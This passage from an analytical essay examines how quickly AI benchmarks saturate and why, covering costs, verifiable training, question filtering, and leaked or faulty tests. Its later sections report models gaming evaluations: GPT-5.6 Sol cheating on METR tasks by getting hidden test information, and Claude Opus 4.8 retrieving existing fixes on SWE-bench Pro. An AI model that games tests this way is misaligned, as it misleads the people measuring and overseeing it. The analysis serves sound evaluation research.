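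Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This is compatible with falling prices. If prices fall tenfold but the next improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much computation, the record run costs ten times as much as before.

Spending more per problem therefore gets a benchmark solved sooner. If the price of a score falls five- to tenfold a year, somebody willing to pay ten times the usual amount can have that score 12 to 17 months before it falls to the usual price. This probably overstates the time gained on any one benchmark. Land paid 20 times as much as a single run of GPT-5.2, and single models passed his score within about six months of his submission, though not necessarily at GPT-5.2's price.

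It is less clear how much of the progress on benchmarks comes from rising budgets. On GPQA Diamond, scores in the main sample rose by 1.30 a year in log-odds, but by only 0.68 at a fixed price, so Gundlach and colleagues associate about half the progress with higher spending. On SWE-bench Verified and AIME, holding price fixed slowed progress by less than a fifth. But most models in this sample never held a record, and among the seven that did on GPQA Diamond, controlling for price made no difference to the rate of progress. With only seven models, whose costs mostly rose over time, a regression can hardly separate the effect of spending from that of better methods. Spending's share of the progress in record scores could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half.

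A benchmark with a small budget can also look unsolved only because nobody has paid for a serious attempt. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page notes that many software benchmarks allow only about $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. One attempt at a large MirrorCode program cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days.

### Training on checkable tasks

A company can also aim training at a particular kind of problem. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to right answers. This requires a quick and reliable way to check solutions, but nobody has to write them out.

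In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this into a general claim. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes only seconds.
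3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
5. Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

A sudoku easily meets the first four, but a new diet does not, because finding out whether it works would take years. Wei adds that people can make a task checkable by doing some work in advance. For example, checking someone else's code by reading it is slow, but with a good set of test cases, you only have to run a program. He says the law holds because fast, accurate checks let a model go through many training steps and learn a lot from each one.

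The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a similar argument by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Karpathy asks whether an AI system can practise a task, which requires being able to restart it, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward for good ones.

Shunyu Yao adds in *The Second Half*, also from 2025, that reinforcement learning has begun to generalise. Researchers used to need a separate method for each field and often spent a whole PhD on one. Now, he writes, a single recipe works for software engineering, competition mathematics, operating a computer and even creative writing. He concludes that the difficult part of AI research will shift from solving problems to choosing them. If he is right, a company can apply its existing recipe to a new benchmark as soon as it has suitable practice problems, without waiting for someone to invent a new method.

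The two essays are consistent, except on creative writing. Readers disagree about what makes a good story, so creative writing fails Wei's first condition and, by his law, should improve much more slowly than mathematics.

Wei's evidence is weaker than his argument. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that a hard-to-score benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there are few of them to compare with the easy ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, makes the same point about real work, where people may disagree about whether a task was done well even after it is finished. Wei's law also covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so no unsolved benchmark can refute it.

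Some checkable benchmarks also last much longer than others, which easy checking does not explain. Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 both have answer keys, but scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose more than three times as fast in log-odds. The supply of practice problems may account for some of the difference. Programs can produce endless variations on grid puzzles, and Land mentions two such generators for the first version of ARC. Questions at the level of Humanity's Last Exam require a specialist to write them, so a company cannot easily make 100,000 more.

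### Checking during the attempt

MirrorCode comes close to an ideal case for verifier's law. While the agent rebuilds a program, it can send the original program any input and look at the output. Epoch AI also gives it a tool that it can use any number of times to run its code on a set of visible tests. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, so the agent sees its score rise gradually as it works. About a third of the tests stay hidden until the end, because an agent that could see them all could store the right outputs in a table. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test.

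Adamczewski thinks that models solved so many early tasks before the release because the specification is so precise. On Epoch AI's podcast he explained that an agent which knows exactly what the program must do also knows how far it has got, so it can keep going for many times the length of its memory. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. (The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so by the strict rule the task remains unsolved.)

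The early success on MirrorCode supports the claim that checkable tasks are solved quickly, and suggests that the skill carries over to new tasks. Companies could not have trained on MirrorCode before it existed, so if training on checkable problems explains the success, the models must have learned something from other software tasks that also applies to this one.

But MirrorCode's results don't distinguish between two ways checking might help. Models may have become good programmers because companies could check code during training, or they may do well because they can check their own work during the test. Running the same tasks without the original program and the visible tests would show how much the models' own checking matters. Models may also remember parts of the original programs, which are open source. Epoch AI thinks memory does not explain most of the results, since models rebuilt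 several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to remember.

Being easy to check has not been enough for the largest programs either. When MirrorCode came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The largest programs are as easy to check as the small ones but take far more work to write.

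### Research progress or skill at one test

People disagree about whether this kind of work advances AI or only raises benchmark scores. The best argument that it advances AI is that good ideas often start in a harness and are later built into models. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique, and reasoning models now do it by themselves. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize expects the best ideas from ARC-AGI-3 harnesses to be built into models too. OpenAI's two memory settings, by contrast, were already part of ChatGPT before anyone tried them on these games, so the gain from them did not come from special knowledge of the test.

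Land's system also offers some evidence of transfer. He tuned it on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, where it scored 76.1%, and its score was only about three points lower on tasks he had never seen. It reached 94.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI without any tuning on that benchmark. But both tests use the same kind of coloured grids, so these results are weak evidence of transfer to other problems. Generating varied attempts and comparing them side by side could well help elsewhere, but the best text format for a grid is probably useless outside ARC-AGI.

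A harness can improve a model's score on one test without helping it on others. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with Duke University on ARC-AGI-3. With a harness that people had built by hand for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently supplied the strategy, and the model could not find one for itself.

Targeted training is harder to judge, because outsiders rarely know which problems a company has trained on. They can, however, compare a model's gain on the benchmark with its gains elsewhere. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. But on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61 at launch, the same as Sol, according to The Next Web. Astra did gain about five points over Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly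 four months of progress at the recent rate.

So Astra improved far more on ARC-AGI-3 than in general. Training on similar games would produce this pattern, but so would a real advance in exploring unfamiliar situations and keeping useful notes, which most of the tests in those indexes hardly measure. A new set of games with different rules and a different format would help distinguish the two explanations, because Astra's lead over Sol should shrink there if OpenAI mainly trained for this test.

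## How the makers' choices affect how long a benchmark lasts

How long a benchmark takes to solve depends partly on how low the first models score on it. Its makers can make that score very low by testing candidate questions on current models and discarding the ones the models get right. Models then have to improve more to solve the benchmark, though usually slightly less than the low first score suggests.

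### Filtering against current models

The questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organisers, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

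Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. They tested questions with images on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions on those models plus o1-mini and o1-preview. If a question had a short exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, one model could get it right, since a model may guess correctly. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Two rounds of human review and later corrections left the 2,500 public questions. Review was necessary because models can fail a question due to some quirk of theirs, even when it doesn't test advanced knowledge.

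This procedure guarantees low first scores. When Phan and colleagues ran the same models on the finished benchmark, GPT-4o still got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%.

### Why scores rebound

The models recovered some points because one failure does not show that a model can never answer a question. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. Removing the questions it answers correctly in one trial leaves about 700. These are no harder for the model than the ones removed, so it will score about 30% on them the next time it takes the test. That looks like a gain of 30 percentage points over its score of zero on those questions in the first trial, although the model has not changed.

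Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes the rebound smaller. Suppose instead that the model has a 90% chance on 200 of the questions and a 15% chance on the other 800. It still averages 30%. But the trial now removes about 180 of the easy questions and only 120 of the hard ones, leaving 20 easy and 680 hard. On these 700 the model can expect 18 + 102 = 120 right answers, or 17%. In general, if the chance of a right answer has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across the questions, the expected score after filtering with one trial is

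$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}$$

If all the questions are equally difficult, the score returns fully to $\mu$, but if the model always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong, the score stays at zero.

The rebound on Humanity's Last Exam was small partly because four to six models had to fail each question, which removes more of the easy questions than a single trial does. Phan and colleagues also set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, so most would tend to repeat their mistakes. o1 did not have this setting, which may help explain why it recovered the most, though it was also the strongest of the four. Contributors could increase the rebound by rewording a question and trying again, because models will eventually fail a question they usually answer correctly.

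Scores this close to zero mean little. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so random guessing on those alone would give an overall score of up to 4.8%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored below that. Phan and colleagues therefore warn that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

### What filtering does to a test

Filtering has side effects that researchers cannot detect from a single benchmark, because nobody knows how the discarded questions would have ranked the models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four existing language tests with each of 18 models and compared the results. Their procedure trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the questions. It removes a question if most of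 the classifiers get it right, and repeats until few questions qualify for removal.

Filtering with a stronger model left a harder test. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models also changed depending on which one did the filtering. This is unsurprising when all the scores fall between 35% and 45%, because a few questions can move a model several places.

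The filter also hurt models unequally. A model's score fell most when the filter used the same underlying model, because the remaining questions were ones that model had gotten wrong. An equally good new model that makes different mistakes would score higher and look like an improvement. Humanity's Last Exam may show this effect. DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions and o1 scored 7.8%, although o1 is three points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. However, the difference in exam scores is small enough to be due to chance.

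Phang and colleagues found that filtering kept too many questions on which the human annotators had disagreed. It should also keep too many questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that answers them correctly will be marked wrong. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts to write a question for Humanity's Last Exam had a wrong key, and that the models were marked wrong on all of them. These would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter, or 16%. Human reviewers would catch some of them, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if doing so took more than five minutes.

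Filtering makes a benchmark last longer when it removes questions that really are easier. If it lowers models' reproducible score from 30% to 5%, they have to gain 2.1 in log-odds to get back to 30%. That would take about five months at the rate scores rose on ARC-AGI-2, and about a year and a half at the rate they rose on Humanity's Last Exam. But a low first score is a poor guide to how long a benchmark will last. ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 started at 3% to 5% and lasted little more than a year, while GPQA started at 39% and took about two years to saturate.

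### Which design choices go with saturation

Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 benchmarks to find out which features matter. They chose text benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports published by AI companies between January 2022 and November 2025, and added others to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded the features of each benchmark. Of the 60, 29 scored high or very high on the saturation index.

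They started with six hypotheses, one of which covered both age and popularity, and also looked at test size.

| Feature | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the test | 56 public, 4 private | No clear difference | Only four private benchmarks |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only saturated more often | Multilingual ones 16 months younger on average |
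| Writers | Experts, crowd workers or programs | Expert-written less saturated | Groups differ in age |
| Answer format | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No clear difference | Small groups |
| Age | Up to 24 months, over 60 months | 42.9% and 54.5% saturated | Not statistically significant |
| Popularity | Citations and use in company reports | No clear link after allowing for age | Few obscure benchmarks in the sample |
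| Templates | 14 templated, 46 not | No clear difference | Only 14 templated benchmarks |
| Test size | Few to many problems | Larger tests less saturated | Partly built into the index |

Akhtar and colleagues conclude from the first row that hiding the test does not prevent saturation, but four private benchmarks are far too few to show whether privacy helps. If privacy made no difference and about half of all benchmarks were saturated, all four private ones would escape saturation about 6% of the time by chance. So even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance.

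They describe age as the strongest factor, but the evidence for this is also thin. With 60 benchmarks in three age groups, a gap of 12 percentage points amounts to only two or three benchmarks. Older benchmarks have also had more time to saturate, so a higher rate among them would not mean that they saturate faster. The sample is biased in the other direction too, because a test that models solved long ago is less likely to appear in five recent company reports. The old benchmarks in the sample are therefore disproportionately those that stayed useful. The rate for young benchmarks may be more striking. If 43% of those under two years old already fail to separate the top models, many benchmarks have short lives whether or not age has the effect described.

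The result on test size follows partly from the index's formula, which gives the same gap between models more weight on a larger test. If the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 90%, the index is 0.80 on a test of 400 problems and 0.34 on one of 10,000. This weighting is justified because a larger test gives more precise scores, but the resulting difference in the index reflects the test's precision, not how fast models learn to solve the problems.

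Having experts write the questions is the most promising design choice, since expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues caution that age could still explain some of the difference. It is also unclear whether the experts' involvement matters in itself or only because they tend to write harder questions. Some expert-written benchmarks in the sample are highly saturated, including MATH-500, with an index of 0.92, and GPQA Diamond. Akhtar and colleagues name the first version of ARC-AGI as one that had remained unsaturated despite long exposure, but Land's system has since scored 94.5% on it.

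A regression with all the features at once explains 88% of the variation in the index, again with age and test size as the most consistent predictors. But sixty benchmarks are few for a model with this many features, and it could fit them closely without being able to predict the index for a new benchmark.

The study therefore gives benchmark makers little firm guidance. Its data show only which benchmarks had saturated by late 2025. Recording how long each benchmark took to saturate after launch would be a better way to test each design choice.

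### Larger tests

There is a statistical reason to make tests larger that doesn't depend on the regression. A test needs about 4,000 problems to distinguish a model with 95% accuracy from one with 94% at the usual level of confidence, if the models' errors are independent. It needs fewer if the models tend to fail on the same problems, as they usually do. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a difference of one percentage point is about two questions.

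Extra problems lengthen a benchmark's life only a little, though. Suppose a larger test can separate models up to a score of 98%, and a smaller one only up to 95%. If the benchmark has a slope of 0.2 and capability rises by 15 points a year, models take about four months to go from 95% to 98%. The larger test gains this extra time only if its ceiling is above 98%. Large tests of expert knowledge are also expensive. The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam came to $200 per question in the public set, and reviewers and contributors who won no prizes also put in time.

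### Regular renewal

Akhtar and colleagues also recommend replacing problems regularly, but their own examples show the limits of doing so. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 despite its regular new questions, and LiveCodeBench, which renews its programming problems in the same way, has an index of 0.77. New problems keep models from scoring well by remembering old answers, but a model that has improved at the task will also do better on the new ones, so a benchmark has to get harder with each renewal to last longer.

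Dynabench has people try to write problems that the current best model will get wrong, but this gets harder as models improve. Kiela and colleagues report that in the later rounds of one such project, ANLI, crowd workers succeeded in less than one in ten attempts. In another, "Beat the AI", writers took longer to produce each valid problem when the model was stronger.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that when researchers alternate between collecting problems that current models get wrong and training models on them, progress can stall after only three rounds. A more complicated design, which arranges data collection and training in a hierarchy, guarantees more progress. These results concern whether the new problems improve models, so a renewed test may stay hard even after that progress stalls. But makers cannot count on the cycle to keep improving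 both the test and the models.

Changing a test also requires good record-keeping. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and similar systems, recommends numbered releases, records of which model and scoring software produced each result, human approval of new problems and clear rules for retirement. Phan and colleagues planned a simple version of this, keeping the original Humanity's Last Exam and putting corrections and new questions into a separate version, HLE-Rolling. Researchers can move to HLE-Rolling once models approach the original's ceiling.

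### Adjustable difficulty

Makers can also choose a kind of task that they can make much harder without designing a new test. Tom Adamczewski had this in mind when he started MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild existing programs. He said on Epoch AI's podcast that these programs could in principle range from utilities with ten lines of code to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions.

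In the framework of Ho and colleagues, a benchmark should last longer if its problems vary widely in difficulty. If capability rises by 15 points a year, a benchmark whose hardest problems are 30 points harder than its easiest will take models about two years longer to finish than if all its problems were like the easiest. But a wide range of difficulty also makes the benchmark less precise. If 400 problems are spread evenly over ten levels of difficulty, only about 40 are at any one level, and most of the rest are far too easy or far too hard to separate two similar models.

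It is also difficult to predict how much harder a larger task will be for an AI system. Adamczewski said he was torn about whether AI could rebuild the biggest software projects. He would be shocked if it rebuilt one that took hundreds of people many years to write, but models had already done far more of MirrorCode than he expected.

### Faster construction

Models keep improving while makers build a benchmark, so building it faster leaves more of its useful life after release. Suppose the best model would score 20% on the planned benchmark today, and the slope and growth in capability are the same as before. The best model would then score 53% on the day of release if building the benchmark takes six months, but 35% if it takes three.

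Adamczewski suspects that academic habits slow benchmark construction, because researchers often share nothing until they have a polished paper. He would rather see makers release early and keep improving the benchmark, as open-source programmers do. He also thinks that MirrorCode, where he was the main experienced engineer, would have been built much faster with three. Mathematicians can write problems for FrontierMath: Open Problems independently, although Greg Burnham reviews them all himself.

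AI can also speed up the work. Adamczewski reluctantly guessed that it makes him about twice as fast, and Burnham gave a similar estimate, though Adamczewski pointed out that people are bad at judging this about themselves. If their estimates are roughly right, AI progress shortens the life of benchmarks but also makes them quicker to replace.

### What early saturation can tell us

Burnham doubts that a long life should be a benchmark's main goal, since even one that is saturated on release quantifies what models can do. He thinks makers should focus on choosing tasks whose results people care about. He contrasts these with quirky tasks like counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which models failed for a time but which revealed little about what AI could do.

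His argument points to a drawback of filtering. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam removed questions that current models could answer, so its first scores were useless for judging how good those models were at expert questions. The 70,000 attempts to write questions are arguably more informative. Specialists competing for prize money tried to write questions the models couldn't answer, and failed roughly four times out of five. That rate is imprecise because some attempts were revisions of the same question, but it gives a much more favorable impression of the models than a score of 8%.

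Long-lasting benchmarks are still needed despite Burnham's argument. A test that every leading model passes when the test is released shows what those models can do, but not which is best or how much better next year's models are. Adamczewski agrees that people want to keep tracking progress. Makers could serve both purposes by publishing models' scores on all the candidate questions, including those later filtered out. The full set would show what current models can do, and the filtered set would leave room to measure later ones.

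## Leaked, faulty and gamed tests

A fast rise in benchmark scores shows fast progress only if models score points by solving the problems. Contamination, repeated tuning against one test set, shortcuts in the problems, and cheating during the test can all raise a score without any gain in ability. Faulty problems usually lower scores, because correct answers are marked wrong.

| Problem | Where it arises | Usual effect on the score | How researchers detect it |
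|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Training | Raises it | Ask the model to reproduce test material, or compare with unpublished problems |
| Repeated tuning | Development | Raises it | Score the system on a second test set |
| Shortcuts | Writing of the problems | Raises it | Read how the model reached its answers |
| Cheating | The test itself | Raises it if nobody notices | Review logs, or close the loophole and run the test again |
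| Faulty problems | Writing or scoring of the problems | Lowers it | Have experts recheck problems that good models fail |

### How each problem works

A contaminated model may have memorized an answer from its training data, or just a detail that makes the problem easier. If it can reproduce test text that was not in its prompt, that text was almost certainly in its training data. This does not prove that its score is too high, since it might have solved the problem anyway.

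Repeated tuning can inflate scores even when no test problems have leaked. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on the same 500 problems. Each score has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and if the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 3 points too high on average. With 10,000 problems, the excess would be less than 1 point. The team can avoid this bias by scoring the chosen version on problems it didn't use to make the choice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes such a precaution, in which METR staff adjust the harness on a small development set of tasks and then run the model on a larger, separate test set.

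Akhtar and colleagues suspect that years of work on a fixed test bring the top scores closer together, though they say their data cannot identify the cause. Teams can tune their models to raise a score even when they cannot see the test problems, which may be why the few private benchmarks in the study's sample saturated much like the public ones.

A shortcut lets a model solve a problem without the skill the problem is meant to test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a likely case. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a research-level problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

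FrontierMath allows models to search the web for mathematics papers, so this was not cheating. The same kind of search could break the rules of a software benchmark whose solutions are online. Whether a shortcut counts as cheating therefore depends on the test's rules, which benchmark makers do not always state clearly.

Problems can be faulty because the answer key is wrong, the question is ambiguous or the scoring program rejects a correct answer. Researchers usually look for faults among the problems that good models fail. This saves a lot of work but tends to miss faults that let wrong answers pass.

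Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality issues, including contamination and wrong answers, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. These 40 were saturated more often than the rest, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9. Researchers have also had more time to find faults in older benchmarks, so the correlation does not show that the faults caused saturation.

### SWE-bench Verified

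SWE-bench (2023) uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report or request and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. Many of the original tasks were faulty, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and published 500 of them in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

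The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One test required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not cover. In one task, for example, the original programmer had fixed three issues at once, but the description covered only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

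The 59.4% figure cannot be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty. A model that failed every faulty task could then score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the record of 80.9%. The audit is also weak evidence about tests that are too lenient, because o3 would probably have passed those tasks consistently, which would have kept them out of the sample.

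OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-point rise in the record score. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by correctly guessing what a programmer would do, but exposure in training could account for much of the recent progress.

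OpenAI looked for contamination in other companies' models as well as its own by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. It gave GPT-5 the task, the official solution and 15 turns to draw details out of the other model. One judge model rated how much the other model's answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away. OpenAI's staff then read the published examples. All three models reproduced official solutions or specific details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

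The test shows that all three had seen some of the benchmark's material. But OpenAI published examples without saying how many tasks each model recognised, so the test can't show how much contamination raised their scores. The test also used versions of the models without extended reasoning, which may not be the ones that set records.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and the same check had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in it. By July OpenAI had withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

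An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both percentages are shares of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. They may be too low, because neither the agents nor the engineers examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

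The best model scored 80.3%, even though an estimated 30% of the tasks are broken. Some broken tasks can still be passed because their tests accept an incomplete fix. The agents found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. The other broken tasks, about a quarter of the total, have tests or instructions that should make a correct solution fail, so a model should score at most 75% to 77%. The best model scored a few points more, so it must have passed some tasks whose requirements it could not properly have known, whether by luck, memory or looking up the answer.

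A study by Cursor, which makes AI coding software, found direct evidence of a model looking up answers, according to the blog of the software vendor Hyrax (2026). In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, it had retrieved the existing fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

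The score fell much less than one would expect from the 63% figure. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix for about 55% of all tasks. If it could have solved none of these by itself, its score would have dropped to 32%. It scored 73%, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of them without the answer. Copying may explain only part of the fall, because blocking the web also stops a model from reading ordinary documentation. Cursor sells a competing coding model, but Hyrax reports that this model's score fell by a similar amount.

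### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the clearest example of a benchmark whose faults hid progress. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, most of them probably real. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

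This figure describes the whole benchmark, so it does not have the selection problem of the SWE-bench Verified audit. But it does not show how many of the errors changed a score. Some errors may have been in problems that no model could solve anyway, and a model can sometimes work out what the author meant.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two corrections from January 2026. The scoring program had mishandled one problem, and rescoring the old answers gave credit to four versions of GPT-5.2 and to GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model. Another problem was misstated, and after Epoch AI fixed it, only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. The test had 48 private problems, so each was worth about 2 percentage points. Faults like these lower the strongest models' scores most, because weaker models would have failed the problems anyway.

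Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, compares GPT-5.5's Tier 4 scores before and after the June revision. The score rose from about 35% to 72.5%. The article attributes most of this rise to the corrections, but they don't seem to explain all of it. At 35%, GPT-5.5 had solved 17 of the 48 private problems. About 29 of the 48 were sound before the revision, so it had solved at most about 59% of the sound ones. If it solved the corrected problems at the same rate, its new score would also be about 59%. The remaining 13 points could come from chance, as the new score has a standard error of 7 points, or from different test settings, since the new figure comes from a secondary leaderboard.

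FrontierMath also carries a risk of contamination, because OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns the original 300 problems. For Tier 4, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, its models should do better on those 28 than on the other 20.

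Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. On Tiers 1 to 3, where OpenAI had all the problems but only 237 of the 290 solutions, the model scored 52% when OpenAI had the solution and 42% when it did not. Neither difference is statistically significant. In an earlier result reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro also did better on the hidden Tier 4 problems, since five of the eight problems it had solved were among the 20 that OpenAI could not see.

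These checks make a large effect on Tier 4 unlikely. They are much weaker for Tiers 1 to 3, where the 95% interval for the difference is about −5 to +25 percentage points. They also depend on the hidden problems being as hard as the others.

### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff look for others. Several people review the flagged runs before METR finalizes the scores.

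METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibits. By this definition, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard harness. It sometimes obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of its instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

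The estimated time horizon depends enormously on how METR scores these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

When a model cheats on a task, counting the run as a failure can underestimate its ability, because it might have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. If METR leaves these runs out, it has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

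The choice of rule makes as much difference as many months of progress. If time horizons double every four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes

$$4 \times \log_2\frac{270}{11.3} \approx 18$$

months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the lowest figure with the result for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the highest with almost seven working weeks.

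METR considers none of the three estimates robust and says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work, which makes the 270-hour figure hard to believe. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had used confidential information. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

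### Effects on the apparent speed of progress

A fault makes progress look faster only if it raises later scores more than earlier ones. Contamination can do this, since companies train later models after a benchmark's problems have spread online. Cheating can too, if more capable models find more loopholes. Faulty problems that count correct answers as wrong make progress look slower, because they lower strong models' scores more than weak models' scores. Progress then seems to stall near the maximum score.

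The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 2.6 in log-odds. When Cursor blocked access to existing fixes, Opus 4.8's score fell by 0.9 in log-odds. If copying raised the record score by the same amount and didn't affect the first score, it would account for about a third of the gain. Without copying, the score would still have risen to about 62%. This is a rough estimate, because the scores come from different test settings and models' memory of the solutions could also have contributed to the gain.

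Exposure to the tasks during training might explain the entire six-point rise in SWE-bench Verified scores before February 2026. The same audit shows that faulty tests rejected correct solutions, so scores may have understated models' ability while overstating their recent progress. Separating these effects would require a corrected test with tasks the models had not seen.

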